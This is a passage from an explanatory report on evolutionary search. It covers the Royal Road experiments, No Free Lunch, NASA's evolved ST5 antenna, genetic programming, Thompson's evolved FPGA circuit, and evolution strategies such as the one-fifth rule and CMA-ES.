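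The theorem also holds for every fitness function, including ones that assign scores at random, so it can't show that genetic algorithms have an advantage on any particular kind of problem. Culberson, in *On the Futility of Blind Search*, adds that schemas are not mathematically special, because a similar theorem holds for practically any way of grouping strings into sets, with suitable terms for the losses. All such theorems follow from the fact that higher-scoring strings leave more copies.

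### The Royal Road experiments

Many people nevertheless believed that crossover would let genetic algorithms beat hill climbing on many hard problems. Mitchell, Forrest and Holland (1992), in *The Royal Road for Genetic Algorithms*, called this a "folk theorem" and designed a function on which it ought to hold. (This is Melanie Mitchell, not the author of the textbook.) Their strings had 64 bits, divided into eight blocks of eight. A block earned 8 points if all its bits were ones and nothing otherwise. Completing particular pairs of neighbouring blocks, either half of the string, or the whole string earned bonuses. Crossover could, for example, combine a string that had the first block with one that had the second.

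In the first tests, the genetic algorithm, with a population of 128, found the best string after 590 generations on average, compared with 1,022 when the researchers switched crossover off. A hill climber never found it in 50 runs, even with more than three times as many evaluations as a typical run of the genetic algorithm. Oddly, the genetic algorithm got faster, needing only 427 generations, when the researchers removed the bonuses for pairs and halves, which they had intended as stepping stones.

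The next comparison had the opposite result. In *When Will a Genetic Algorithm Outperform Hill Climbing?*, Mitchell, Holland and Forrest used a version called R1, which had the same eight blocks but no bonuses, so the best string scored 64. They ran each method 200 times. Their three hill climbers differed in seemingly small ways, which Mitchell and Forrest describe step by step in *Fitness Landscapes*.

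| Method | How it moves | Average evaluations on R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm | Selection, crossover and mutation | 61,334 |
| Steepest-ascent hill climbing | Tries every one-bit flip and takes the best improvement | Never succeeded within 256,000 |
| Next-ascent hill climbing | Takes the first one-bit flip that improves the score | Never succeeded within 256,000 |
| Random-mutation hill climbing | Flips one random bit and keeps the result if it is no worse | 6,179 |

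The first two hill climbers start again from a new random string when no single flip raises the score, which happens almost at once on R1. A flip that takes a block from five ones to six doesn't raise the score, so these methods reject it. Random-mutation hill climbing accepts changes that leave the score the same, so the bits in each unfinished block change at random until they are all ones. It rejects any flip that would break a completed block.

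Mitchell and colleagues calculated how long this should take. A single block on its own takes about 301 evaluations. In the full string, flips that land in completed blocks are wasted, so if *j* blocks are unfinished, only *j* flips in 8 can be useful. This leads to the estimate

$$301.2\times 8\times\left(1+\tfrac12+\dots+\tfrac18\right)\approx 6{,}549$$

which is close to the measured 6,179. The sum is the same kind as in the OneMax bound, and for a similar reason, since progress gets slower as fewer blocks remain.

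The genetic algorithm was ten times slower, at least partly because of *hitchhiking*. When a string completes a new block, its high score gives it many descendants, which inherit its 0s as well as its 1s. Soon most of the population has the same 0s in some other block, often a neighbouring one. Crossover can't create a 1 where both parents have a 0, so the population is stuck there until mutation supplies the missing 1s. This nearly happened at position 4 in the hand-worked example. Hitchhiking also explains why the stepping stones did harm in the earlier experiment. The larger a string's bonus, the faster its descendants took over, and the more completed blocks the rest of the population lost.

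To see what a genetic algorithm could achieve without this problem, Mitchell and colleagues analysed an idealized version. It draws a new random string each time and copies any missing block it finds into a saved string. For R1, their formula gives about 700 evaluations, roughly a ninth of what the hill climber should need, because each new string tests all eight blocks at once, whereas a one-bit flip tests only one. The idealized version's number of evaluations is a lower limit for a real genetic algorithm. But this version works only if the programmer tells it what the blocks are, and a programmer who knew that could write down the answer.

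A real genetic algorithm can get closer to the idealized one under certain conditions. The population must be large, and selection must be weak enough that no position becomes the same in every string. Selection must also be strong enough to preserve completed blocks, and crossover must be frequent enough to combine them soon after they appear. The string must have many blocks, because the possible speed-up grows with their number. Mitchell and Forrest note that these requirements partly conflict. For instance, a high mutation rate maintains variety but also breaks up completed blocks.

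Mitchell and colleagues then built a function, R4, that should suit a genetic algorithm better. It had 128 bits in 16 blocks, and a string's score rose by the same small amount for each new level it reached: one block, then a particular pair, then a particular four, then a particular eight. They used a population of 500. The two methods took about as long as each other to complete a first block, but the genetic algorithm reached a pair and a group of four much faster, and reached a group of four about twice as often. Neither method completed a group of eight within a million evaluations.

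The scoring rule probably explains much of this. On R4, a string with four scattered blocks scores no more than a string with one, so the hill climber can lose three of them without lowering its score. A population can hold different blocks in different strings. The results were preliminary, from 37 runs, and R4 had been designed to favour the genetic algorithm. They show that crossover can win, but not that it often does on problems people care about. Nearly a decade after the first Royal Road paper, *Potholes on the Royal Road* (Belding, 2001) still described the building-block hypothesis as controversial.

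### No free lunch, in four strings

The "No Free Lunch" theorems show that comparisons like these can't establish one method as the best for all problems. A very small case shows why. There are four strings of two bits, so if each can score 0 or 1, there are 16 possible fitness functions.

Two searches, a climber and a descender, both begin by scoring 00 and then 01. If 01 scores higher than 00, the climber tries 11, which is next to 01. Otherwise it tries 10, which is next to 00. The descender moves towards the lower score instead. Whatever the first two scores are, four of the 16 functions match them. The climber's third string scores 1 in two of those four, and so does the descender's. Over all 16 functions, each method finds a 1 within three evaluations in 14 cases.

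The climber gains an advantage only if the functions have some structure. Suppose the score is the number of bits that match a hidden target string. There are now four possible functions, one for each target.

| Hidden target | Evaluations for the climber | Evaluations for the descender |
|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 |
| 01 | 2 | 2 |
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 11 | 3 | 4 |
| Average | 2.25 | 2.75 |

Checking the strings in any fixed order would take 2.5 tries on average. The climber does better because nearby strings have similar scores, and the descender does worse for the same reason. The descender would do better than the climber on some other set of functions.

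Culberson, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta, explains the theorem by imagining an adversary inside the evaluator. Each time the search submits a new string, the adversary makes up a random score and records it in case the same string comes up again. The scores don't depend on how the search picks its strings, so no search can do better than another. Since the adversary is equally likely to produce any possible fitness function, this amounts to averaging over all of them.

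By the same argument, if every string has a different score, a search that evaluates 1,410 different strings of 100 bits will find the best string for only about one in 10²⁷ of the possible functions. OneMax is not typical of the functions the theorem covers.

But the functions people want to optimise aren't typical either. The adversary needs an enormous memory because a typical function has no description shorter than a full list of its scores. Fitness functions that a programmer can write down and a computer can evaluate quickly belong to a much smaller class. Culberson considered it an open question whether a similar theorem holds for that class.

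He also argued that No Free Lunch is a weaker restriction than standard complexity theory. The theorem applies to a search that receives only scores. Complexity theory implies that some problems, such as finding the best route through many cities, have no fast general solution even when the program can read the whole table of distances. That conclusion depends on the unproved conjecture that P ≠ NP, whereas No Free Lunch is proved. But the complexity result concerns specific problems that people want to solve, and removing the table can only make them harder. In Culberson's view, someone with a problem has no reason to expect a genetic algorithm to work better than another method, and has to find a representation and operators that fit the problem.

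No Free Lunch also applies to searches that modify themselves. A program that rewrites its own variation and selection in response to scores is still a rule for choosing the next candidate from the scores so far, so averaged over all functions it does no better than a search that never changes. Culberson makes this point about genetic algorithms that evolve their own encodings, which he expects to be generally fruitless unless the problems share some property that the evolving encoding can exploit. The theorem therefore doesn't distinguish search from self-improvement. It implies that self-improvement can help only when later problems, or later stages of the same problem, resemble the earlier ones.

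An early experiment described in Tom Mitchell's chapter fits this expectation. GABIL, a genetic algorithm from 1993, learned rules for classifying examples. On 12 artificial problems, its rules were right 92.1% of the time on average. The researchers then added two operators that made rules more general, and the average rose to 95.2%. Next they added two bits to each string, which determined whether each new operator could act on that string. These bits evolved with the rest of the string, so the run could influence how it varied its candidates. Adding these bits improved results on some problems and worsened them on others.

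### De Jong's objection

All of these comparisons count the evaluations a search needs to find the best string. De Jong, in *Genetic Algorithms Are NOT Function Optimizers*, objects that Holland never designed his algorithm for that purpose. Holland wanted to build systems that adapt to an uncertain and changing environment. Such a system tries to get the highest total score from a limited number of trials, so it should try promising kinds of candidate often and keep some trials for exploring. A hard-to-find peak may not be worth the trials needed to find it.

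De Jong supports this with a run of a standard genetic algorithm on the function *x*², with values of *x* between 0 and 4 coded as bit strings. The population soon moved close to 4, but it did not fill with copies of the best string. After several hundred generations, mutation and crossover were still producing new variants as fast as selection removed them. In such an algorithm, the best string may appear and then vanish, or never appear.

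He also says that genetic algorithms lack a "killer instinct". If scores range from 0 to 100, most of the population will soon score above 99. Under the roulette rule, a string that scores 100 then has only a 0.012% better chance of being selected than one that scores 99.988. This hardly matters if the goal is a high total score, but it does if the goal is to find the best answer.

Engineers' remedies include always keeping the best string found so far, selecting by rank instead of score, and rescaling the scores as the population improves. De Jong agrees that these changes can produce powerful optimizers, but he objects that people then apply Holland's theory of the original algorithm to the modified ones. He also thinks nobody should have been surprised when a function full of good building blocks turned out to be hard for a genetic algorithm.

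This is a fair criticism of how people used the theory, but random-mutation hill climbing would probably have beaten the genetic algorithm on R1 by total score too. It finds the best string after about 6,000 evaluations, and every one-bit flip of that string still scores 56 out of 64. The genetic algorithm takes ten times as long to find the string for the first time. De Jong's argument is stronger when the fitness function changes during the run, because a varied population may already contain candidates that suit the new conditions.

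Whatever Holland intended, most people who use genetic algorithms want a good solution with a reasonable amount of computation, so they need to know whether simpler methods do as well. The results have often been close. Juels and Wattenberg, at the University of California at Berkeley, tested simple hill climbing on two problems from the genetic algorithm literature, evolving a program for a logic task with 11 inputs and scheduling jobs on machines. Their hill climbers did as well as the genetic algorithms designed for those problems, or better. Designing a good hill climber for the scheduling problem also showed them how to improve the genetic algorithm's encoding. They proposed hill climbing as a baseline for judging genetic algorithms, which treats a genetic algorithm as one search method among several, with a measurable running time that a simpler method may beat.

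## Antennas, circuits and programs evolved since the 1990s

Engineers mostly use evolutionary search on problems where, unlike in OneMax, nobody knows the best answer, and they judge the search by whether the resulting product works. NASA flew an evolved antenna on three satellites in 2006.

### The antenna on Space Technology 5

NASA's Space Technology 5 (ST5) mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across and weighing about 25 kilograms. Their job was to test new technology and measure the effects of solar activity on the Earth's magnetic field. Each satellite had one antenna on top and one underneath. Lohn, Linden and colleagues (2003), in *Evolutionary Design of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission*, give the main requirements:

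- The antenna had to transmit at 8,470 MHz and receive at about 7,209 MHz.
- It had to weigh less than 165 grams and fit in a cylinder 15.24 cm high and wide.
- It could reflect very little of the signal back down its feed line. The measure of this is the voltage standing wave ratio (VSWR), which is 1 for an antenna that reflects nothing. The limits were 1.2 for transmitting and 1.5 for receiving.
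- Its gain had to be at least 0 dBic in every direction between 40° and 80° from the vertical. An antenna with a gain of 0 dBic in some direction is as strong there as an ideal one that radiates equally in all directions.

A laboratory at New Mexico State University had the contract to design the antenna by conventional methods and produced one with four wires wound in a helix. Lohn's group worked separately on an evolved design.

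The group decided that the antenna would have four identical wire arms, so the search only had to find the shape of one arm. They wrote two genetic algorithms. In one, a candidate was a list of coordinates, with 12 numbers for an arm of four straight segments. In the other, it was a short program for building the arm, in the style of the drawing language LOGO. The instruction `forward` added a wire of a given length and thickness, and three `rotate` instructions changed the direction of the next wire. The arm branched wherever an instruction had two successors.

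A simulator calculated each candidate's VSWR, and its gain at intervals of 5°. The branching version then combined these into a score, with lower scores being better:

$$F = \text{vswr}\times\text{gain}\times\text{outlier}$$

The first factor is the product of two adjusted VSWR values, one for each frequency. A transmitting value *v* above 1.15 becomes *v* + 2(*v* − 1.15), which penalizes it more heavily, and a value below 1.1 counts as 1.1. The receiving value follows the same rule with 1.25 in place of 1.15. The second factor is 1 plus a tenth of the gain's shortfall below 0.5 dBic, summed over all sampled directions. The third is 1 plus 0.1 for each direction with a gain below 0.01 dBic.

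Suppose a candidate has a VSWR of 1.3 for transmitting and 1.2 for receiving, and its gain is −0.5 dBic in 20 directions and high enough elsewhere. The transmitting value becomes 1.6, so the first factor is 1.6 × 1.2 = 1.92. The other two factors are both 3, so *F* is about 17.3. Correcting the 20 weak directions would reduce *F* to 1.92. The best possible score is 1.21. Reducing the VSWR below 1.1 doesn't improve the score, so selection doesn't favor lower values.

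Simulating the whole satellite would have been slow, so the group treated the surface under the antenna as an infinite flat plate and later rechecked the designs on a plate of realistic size. To allow for imperfect manufacturing, the branching version scored each candidate several times, with small random errors in its angles and wire thickness, and used the worst score. Antennas evolved this way also tended to work over a wider range of frequencies.

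The branching version had a population of 200, and the non-branching version had a population of 50. The non-branching version kept half its population each round and stopped after at most 100 rounds, so it scored about 2,500 designs in a run. According to SpaceNews, the computers took about ten hours to produce the first design.

The best branching antenna had an irregular shape that the group thought an expert would probably not have come up with. Its building program was much longer than necessary, with up to a dozen rotations in a row where two would have been enough. Nothing in *F* penalized extra instructions. In a test chamber, the antenna met the requirements except for VSWR, which was slightly too high. The group attributed this to a mismatch in the test equipment.

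While this antenna was going through flight tests, NASA moved the mission to a much lower orbit, so the antenna also needed a gain of at least −5 dBic within 40° of the vertical. As Linden, Hornby and colleagues explain, an antenna with four identical arms has no gain straight up, because of its symmetry. The search covered only antennas of this kind, so it could not have found an acceptable design however long it ran.

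The engineers changed the search space to single-arm antennas without branches, which had been hard to build accurately. They also rewrote the fitness function to use a separate target and weight for each angle from the vertical, and added a term that rewarded even gain all the way around, since the satellites would spin about 40 times a minute. They had a new antenna less than a month after the change of orbit.

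People quickly adapted the system to a new problem. Neither run changed the code that varied, scored and selected the candidates. Each run produced a design for a bent-wire antenna, and that design played no part in running the search.

Linden and colleagues compared pairs of antennas on a mock-up of the satellite.

| Antennas on the mock-up | Efficiency |
|---|---|
| Two conventional | 38% |
| One conventional, one evolved | 80% |
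| Two evolved | 93% |

Each satellite carried one evolved antenna and one conventional one, so the mixed pair is closest to what flew. The evolved antenna also needed no phasing circuit and took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the conventional one.

The group's summaries differ on whether the evolved antennas were better than the contractor's. *Human-competitive evolved antennas* (Lohn, Hornby and Linden, 2008) describes the two original evolved designs as "comparable in performance" to the contractor's antenna. *Computer-Automated Evolution of an X-Band Antenna for NASA's Space Technology 5 Mission* (Hornby, Lohn and Linden, 2011) says that both outperformed it. The designs are difficult to rank directly because the two teams had slightly different aims. The contractor also worked towards a list of "desired" gains, which were highest near the horizontal.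 The contractor's antenna did not strictly meet the original gain requirement, but the mission's managers accepted it.

The antenna is also no evidence that a genetic algorithm was the best search method. Lohn's group say they did not try to compare their algorithms with each other or with other methods, because their goal was an antenna that met the requirements. A hill climber might have done as well. For a later NASA satellite, Linden and colleagues combined an evolutionary algorithm with a hill climber that makes random moves.

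### Programs as trees

Evolving the building programs for the branching antenna is a form of *genetic programming*, in which the candidates are computer programs. John Koza described the method in a 1992 book, after other researchers had bred simple programs and sets of rules in the 1980s. *Human-competitive results produced by genetic programming* (Koza, 2010) traces the idea to Alan Turing, who in 1948 listed "genetical or evolutionary search" among three ways to make machines intelligent.

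Koza represents a program as a tree. In the tree for *x* + (2 × *x*), the plus sign is at the top and has two branches. One ends in *x*, and the other leads to a multiplication sign, whose branches end in 2 and *x*. Before the run, the programmer chooses which operations and inputs may appear. Crossover picks a random point in each parent and swaps everything below those points.

The fitness function usually consists of test cases, which are inputs with known correct outputs. Suppose the correct outputs for *x* = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 0, 2, 6 and 12, and the score is the total error, so lower is better. Swapping 2 × *x* in the first parent with *x* × *x* in the second produces the two children below.

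| Program | Outputs for 0, 1, 2, 3 | Total error |
|---|---|---|
| First parent: *x* + (2 × *x*) | 0, 3, 6, 9 | 4 |
| Second parent: (*x* × *x*) − 1 | −1, 0, 3, 8 | 10 |
| First child: *x* + (*x* × *x*) | 0, 2, 6, 12 | 0 |
| Second child: (2 × *x*) − 1 | −1, 1, 3, 5 | 12 |

Both children are valid programs, because one complete branch can always replace another in arithmetic like this. Crossover on the van's routes needed a repair step to produce valid routes. The first child passes all four test cases, but so would a program that added *x*(*x* − 1)(*x* − 2)(*x* − 3) to it. For *x* = 4, the child gives 20 and the other program gives 44, so a programmer who wanted 20 would need more than those four test cases to tell them apart.

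Koza's group evolved electrical circuits using trees of building instructions, which the antenna designers later used too. The instructions turned a simple starting circuit, often with one modifiable wire, into a complete one, and a simulator measured how it behaved. In one run the goal was a filter that lets low frequencies through and blocks high ones. The best circuit in the first random population had a single working part, a capacitor, which filtered the signal slightly. The final circuit was a ladder with seven rungs, each with a capacitor and an inductor. Koza explains that a random circuit with many parts almost never has them all connected correctly and with suitable values, so a run usually starts from a circuit with one useful part and adds to it.

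In 1996, Spector and Stoffel included instructions that let an evolved program change its own structure while running. Such a program is self-modifying by Yampolskiy's definitions, but it could not change the code that scored candidates and bred new ones.

### Human-competitive results

Koza wanted a standard for evolved results that did not depend on how clever the method seemed. He calls a result *human-competitive* if it meets at least one of eight criteria:

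- It matches or improves on a patented invention, or would qualify for a new patent.
- It is at least as good as a result that a peer-reviewed journal published as new.
- It is at least as good as a result in a database kept by an internationally recognized panel of experts.
- It is publishable as a new scientific result, regardless of the fact that a machine produced it.
- It is at least as good as the latest human solution to a long-standing problem on which people had made steady progress.
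- It is at least as good as a result that counted as an achievement when somebody first found it.
- It solves a problem of indisputable difficulty.
- It wins or holds its own in a regulated contest against people or programs written by people.

By 2010 Koza had counted 76 human-competitive results from genetic programming, in fields including quantum computing, lens design, robotics and software repair. The ST5 antenna is on his list, and Lohn, Hornby and Linden also submitted it for recognition as a human-competitive result.

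Some of the criteria are much harder to meet than others. One entry is a rule for a classification problem on cellular automata (grids of simple cells that update together) that beat every rule people had written for it at the time. Another is a soccer program that finished in the middle of a field of 34 human-written programs at the 1998 RoboCup competition. Reinventing the low-pass filter that George Campbell patented in 1917 also counts. None of the criteria depends on how much computation a result took, or whether a simpler search would have found it.

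Most of the reinventions differed from the patented designs. Koza examined six patented circuits and six patented lens systems whose functions genetic programming had duplicated. Only one evolved design in each group infringed the patent. The others either used the inventor's principle in a different structure or solved the problem in a new way. According to Koza, there are many ways to satisfy a specification, and nothing in the search favored the one a person had thought of. The fitness function included only the specification, not the other considerations that may have influenced the inventor.

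Koza's group evolved new controllers, and new rules for tuning controllers, that outperformed standard ones. The group received a US patent for both in 2005. The run that produced them took almost 29 days and left the genetic programming software unchanged.

### A circuit that depended on its chip

Koza's circuits and the ST5 antenna evolved in simulation, but Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, tested every candidate on a real chip. He used a field-programmable gate array, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections can be changed by loading new settings into the chip's memory. The experiment in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) used a corner of 10 by 10 cells. Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured all 100 cells.

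The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. A clock would have made this easy, but Thompson provided neither a clock nor any parts outside the chip. Each cell on the chip responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the waves the circuit had to tell apart.

The population was 50. For each candidate, the equipment played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order and added up the output voltage during each burst. If $i_t$ is the total for burst *t*, and $S_1$ and $S_{10}$ are the sets of 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts, the score was

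$$\text{fitness}=\frac{1}{10}\left|\,k_1\sum_{t\in S_1} i_t\;-\;k_2\sum_{t\in S_{10}} i_t\,\right|$$

A high score means that the average output differs strongly between the tones, and the absolute value allows either tone to produce the higher output. Thompson set the constants $k_1$ and $k_2$ so that a circuit that passed its input straight through would score zero. Without this adjustment, such circuits scored slightly above zero, and the search got stuck on them. An earlier scoring method, based only on whether the output was above or below a threshold, had failed because it gave no credit for small improvements.

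The best circuit in the first population produced 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 rounds, the best one mostly copied its input. By round 2,800 the output was nearly right, and after about 4,100 rounds Thompson could see no errors on an oscilloscope. The experiment ran for 5,000 rounds and took two to three weeks, nearly all of it spent playing five seconds of tones to each candidate.

Thompson then worked out which cells the final circuit needed by fixing as many as possible at constant values without changing the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 of the 100 were necessary. Some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output, so they must have influenced their neighbours in some other way. Thompson suggested the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. Digital designers normally try to prevent such effects.

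The circuit also depended on its surroundings. During the run the chip's temperature had stayed between about 26 and 36 °C, and the circuit worked throughout that range. When Thompson warmed the chip to 43 °C with a light bulb, or cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, the output began to show errors. Moving the circuit to a different corner of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, and it also did worse on a second chip of the same type. Later attempts to reproduce its behaviour in a digital simulation or with separate components failed.

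The search was working correctly. Thompson's equipment scored the whole physical set-up, including the particular chip and the room it was in, as well as the pattern of connections in the 1,800 bits, so selection favoured whatever worked there. The ST5 group had the opposite problem, because their simulator might leave out something that mattered in a real antenna. The remedies are similar. The ST5 group added random manufacturing errors to each simulation, and Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages.

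After the move to the new corner, the search needed 100 more rounds to get back to perfect performance, compared with about 4,100 the first time. The second search started from a population of good circuits, one of which already scored within 0.1% of perfect in the new position, so the faster result is not evidence that the program had become better at evolving circuits.

### Why large programs are harder

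Evolutionary search is still regularly used for problems of this size. Since 2023, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, working with Ohio State University, have extended the antenna work with an algorithm that combines basic shapes without requiring them to specify the type of antenna. In January 2025, Akiba and colleagues at the Tokyo company Sakana AI published *Evolutionary optimization of model merging recipes*, which describes evolving recipes for combining existing language models. One run combined a Japanese model with models trained for mathematics and produced a model that could do mathematics in Japanese.

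Evolving large programs has been much less successful. In *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (2018), Yampolskiy reviewed the field and concluded that nobody had evolved substantial software from scratch without human help. He thought that the main obstacle was the amount of computation required, and that the field's gains had come mostly from more computing power.

Koza had already published figures that fit the second point. They cover the 28 human-competitive results his group obtained on successive computers.

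| Computer | Period | Speed relative to the first | Human-competitive results |
|---|---|---|---|
| LISP machine | 1987–1994 | 1 | 0 |
| 64 transputers | 1994–1997 | 9 | 2 |
| 64-node Parsytec | 1995–2000 | 204 | 12 |
| 70-node Alpha | 1999–2001 | 1,481 | 2 |
| 1,000-node Pentium II | 2000–2002 | 13,900 | 12 |

The results also became more impressive, progressing from toy problems to old patented inventions, then recent ones, and finally new inventions. Koza concluded that genetic programming would produce more results, and more complex ones, if computers kept doubling in power every 18 months. At that rate, a run that took 80 hours would take 48 minutes a decade later.

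The table is weaker evidence than it looks for either Koza's conclusion or Yampolskiy's, because the group's methods and choice of problems changed over those 15 years along with its computers. The Alpha machine was seven times as fast as the Parsytec but yielded a sixth as many results, though it was in use for less time.

Even if computing power did drive the progress, it might not be enough for large programs. If each position in a program can hold any of ten symbols, each added symbol multiplies the number of possible programs by ten, so an exhaustive search with 13,900 times the power could handle programs only about four symbols longer. Evolution can do far better when partly correct programs score higher than useless ones. Partial designs did score higher for Koza's circuits and lenses, since one capacitor filters a little and one lens focuses roughly. But much of a large program does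 nothing useful until many other parts work, so a partly correct one may score no higher than a useless one.

So Koza and Yampolskiy can both be right. Koza recommended the method for problems with a clear objective and a good simulator, where an approximate answer is acceptable. Most of the results on his list are small structures evolved for such problems. Software repair is also on the list, but it starts from a program that people have written.

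A random edit to a long program usually breaks it, but a language model trained on human code can now propose edits that run and have a sensible purpose. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, uses language models to write the variations in an evolutionary search. Language models can also write substantial software without evolutionary search. Yampolskiy's observation still holds for evolution that starts from random programs and makes random changes, but a search that uses a language model starts with a great deal of human programming knowledge, which the model acquired before the run began.

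## Evolution strategies that adjust their own mutations

In nearly all the runs described so far, the program made its mutations the same way throughout. Since the 1970s, evolution strategies, the method of the Berlin school, have adjusted the size of their mutations according to how the run is going. Later versions also adjust the shape. Evolution strategies are the oldest widely used searches that change part of how they search.

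### Why a fixed step size stalls

A candidate in an evolution strategy is usually a list of *n* numbers. A mutation adds a random amount to each number, drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on zero. The standard deviation of that distribution, σ, is the *step size*.

The standard test problem is to minimize the squared distance to a target point. *Evolution strategies* (Beyer and Schwefel, 2002) shows a run on this problem with one parent, one child and ten variables. The target is zero, every variable starts at 10, and σ stays at 1. The error drops quickly at first, then almost stops falling.

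The reason is that the step size no longer suits the distance. For σ = 1 and ten variables, the chance that a mutation lands closer to the target has an exact formula, which gives these averages:

| Distance from the target | Average tries for one improvement |
|---|---|
| 31.6 (the start) | 2.3 |
| 10 | 3.1 |
| 2 | 77 |
| 1 | about 9,200 |
| 0.5 | about 4.9 million |

A typical mutation moves the candidate about 3 units in total, so from a distance of 0.5 nearly all mutations overshoot. With a tiny step size of σ = 0.001, almost half of all mutations succeed, but the search would need roughly 80,000 evaluations to cover the initial distance. Ingo Rechenberg called the narrow range of useful step sizes the "evolution window", and on this problem the window moves as the search gets closer.

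### The one-fifth rule

Rechenberg calculated that, with the ideal step size, about 27% of mutations succeed for squared distance and 18% for a very different function shaped like a corridor. As a compromise, he proposed aiming for one success in five. σ should increase when mutations succeed more often than that, because the steps are too small, and decrease when they succeed less often.

*Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* (Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers, 2018) analyses a simple version of the rule. The program multiplies the step size σ by a constant α after a success and by $\alpha^{-1/4}$ after a failure, so one success and four failures leave σ unchanged. With α = 2, a success doubles the step size and a failure cuts it by about 16%.

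Here is a short run with two variables and made-up random draws. The parent starts at (6, 8), where the squared distance is 100.

| Trial | Step size | Child | Squared distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | (5.5, 6.8) | 76.5 | Kept |
| 2 | 2 | (6.1, 4.0) | 53.2 | Kept |
| 3 | 4 | (9.3, 6.0) | 122.5 | Rejected |
| 4 | 3.36 | (2.74, 2.32) | 12.9 | Kept |
| 5 | 6.73 | (5.43, −5.08) | 55.3 | Rejected |
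| 6 | 5.66 | (−4.62, 3.45) | 33.2 | Rejected |

The initial step size is small for a distance of 10, and two quick successes raise it. After trial 4, the parent is only 3.6 from the target and the step size is far too large, so the failures start to reduce it. A smaller α would make these changes in step size smaller.

The rule controls only the step size, and it can fail in a sharp-edged valley, where fewer than a fifth of mutations may be improvements, however small the mutations are. The rule then keeps shrinking the step size, so the search stops short of the optimum.

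### Step sizes that evolve

Hans-Paul Schwefel's alternative, *self-adaptation*, needs no count of successes. Each candidate carries its own step size along with its *n* numbers. To make a child, the program changes the step size and then uses the new value to change the numbers:

$$\sigma' = \sigma\,e^{\tau z_0}, \qquad x_i' = x_i + \sigma' z_i$$

The *z*'s are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1. The constant τ determines how fast step sizes can change, and Beyer and Schwefel suggest $1/\sqrt{n}$ as a first guess. With ten variables, the random factor lies between 0.73 and 1.37 about two-thirds of the time.

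Selection uses only the child's score, but a child that survives keeps the step size that produced it. Step sizes therefore spread by hitchhiking, as the useless zeros did in the Royal Road populations, but here the effect is useful. The program has to change the step size before making the child, because otherwise the child's score would not reflect the new value.

Schwefel also had the program discard all the parents each round, even those better than every child, which critics in the 1970s found absurd. Letting parents survive indefinitely could make the run stagnate, because a parent that reached a good position by luck might have a step size too small to get any further.

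A candidate can also carry a separate step size for each variable, plus settings that make variables change together. For *n* variables, that makes *n*(*n* + 1)/2 settings in total, which are difficult to evolve by trial and error in a small population. Beyer and Schwefel also point out that self-adaptation can lead to a local optimum, because selection favors settings that help in the current round over those that would help more in the long run.

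### CMA-ES

Nikolaus Hansen and Andreas Ostermeier's covariance matrix adaptation method (CMA-ES) calculates its settings from the steps that worked instead of mutating them at random. *The CMA Evolution Strategy* (Hansen, 2016) derives it in full. The program stores a mean *m*, its current best guess; a step size σ; and a *covariance matrix* *C*, which describes the shape of the cloud of mutations. Each round has five steps.

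**Sample.** The program draws λ candidates around the mean:

$$x_k \sim m + \sigma\,\mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

At the start *C* is usually the identity matrix, which gives a round cloud. Other matrices stretch the cloud and tilt it.

**Rank.** The program sorts the candidates by score. Later steps use only their order, so minimizing the distance and minimizing its square produce the same run.

**Move the mean.** The new mean is a weighted average of the best candidates, typically the top half, with larger weights for better ones:

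$$m_{\text{new}} = \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, x_{i:\lambda}$$

Here $x_{i:\lambda}$ is the *i*-th best of the λ candidates, and the weights add up to 1. The mean tracks where good solutions are.

**Update the step size.** The program keeps a running sum of the mean's recent moves, called the *evolution path*. Six moves of length 1 in the same direction add up to 6, and six moves back and forth add up to 0. Six moves at right angles to one another add up to $\sqrt{6}$, or about 2.4, which is also roughly what random selection would produce. A longer path means that fewer, larger steps would have covered the same ground, so σ goes up. A shorter one means that the moves are cancelling out, so σ goes down. If $p_\sigma$ is the path, rescaled to allow for the shape of the cloud, the update is

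$$\sigma_{\text{new}} = \sigma \exp\left(\frac{c_\sigma}{d_\sigma}\left(\frac{\lVert p_\sigma\rVert}{E\lVert\mathcal{N}(0,I)\rVert}-1\right)\right)$$

The denominator is the path's expected length under random selection, and $c_\sigma$ and $d_\sigma$ are constants. This update adjusts the search to a suitable scale.

**Update the covariance.** Let $y_i = (x_{i:\lambda} - m)/\sigma$ be the step from the old mean to the *i*-th best candidate, and let $p_c$ be a second evolution path. In a version that uses only the successful steps, the update is

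$$C_{\text{new}} = (1-c_1-c_\mu)\,C + c_1\,p_c p_c^{\mathsf T} + c_\mu \sum_{i=1}^{\mu} w_i\, y_i y_i^{\mathsf T}$$

The update gives the old matrix slightly less weight and stretches the cloud of samples along directions that have recently succeeded. In one of Hansen's examples, *C* starts as the identity matrix, the learning rate is 0.17, and a successful step changes the first variable by −0.59 and the second by −2.2. The variance of the first variable falls from 1 to 0.89, and that of the second rises from 1 to 1.65.

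This update fits the cloud to the shape of the function. Suppose the function is $x^2 + 10{,}000\,y^2$, which has long, thin elliptical contours. A round cloud small enough for *y* makes hardly any progress in *x*. The best cloud is 100 times wider in *x* than in *y*, which makes the problem equivalent to minimizing $x^2 + y^2$ with a round cloud. For functions like this one, the ideal covariance matrix is proportional to the inverse of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that classical methods use. CMA-ES approximates this ideal matrix using only the rankings of the sampled points.

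### Whether progress accelerates

When the program minimizes squared distance, the best step size is proportional to the remaining distance. If the program keeps that ratio constant, the search at a distance of 0.5 is a half-size copy of the search at a distance of 1, with the same chance of success and the same percentage gain. In the best case, according to Hansen, the step length falls by a factor of about 1.28 every *n* evaluations, where *n* is the number of variables, and the distance falls at the same rate. With ten variables, the distance halves about every 28 evaluations, whether from 1 to 0.5 or from 0.001 to 0.0005. The fixed step size needed about 9,200 evaluations at a distance of 1 to make any improvement.

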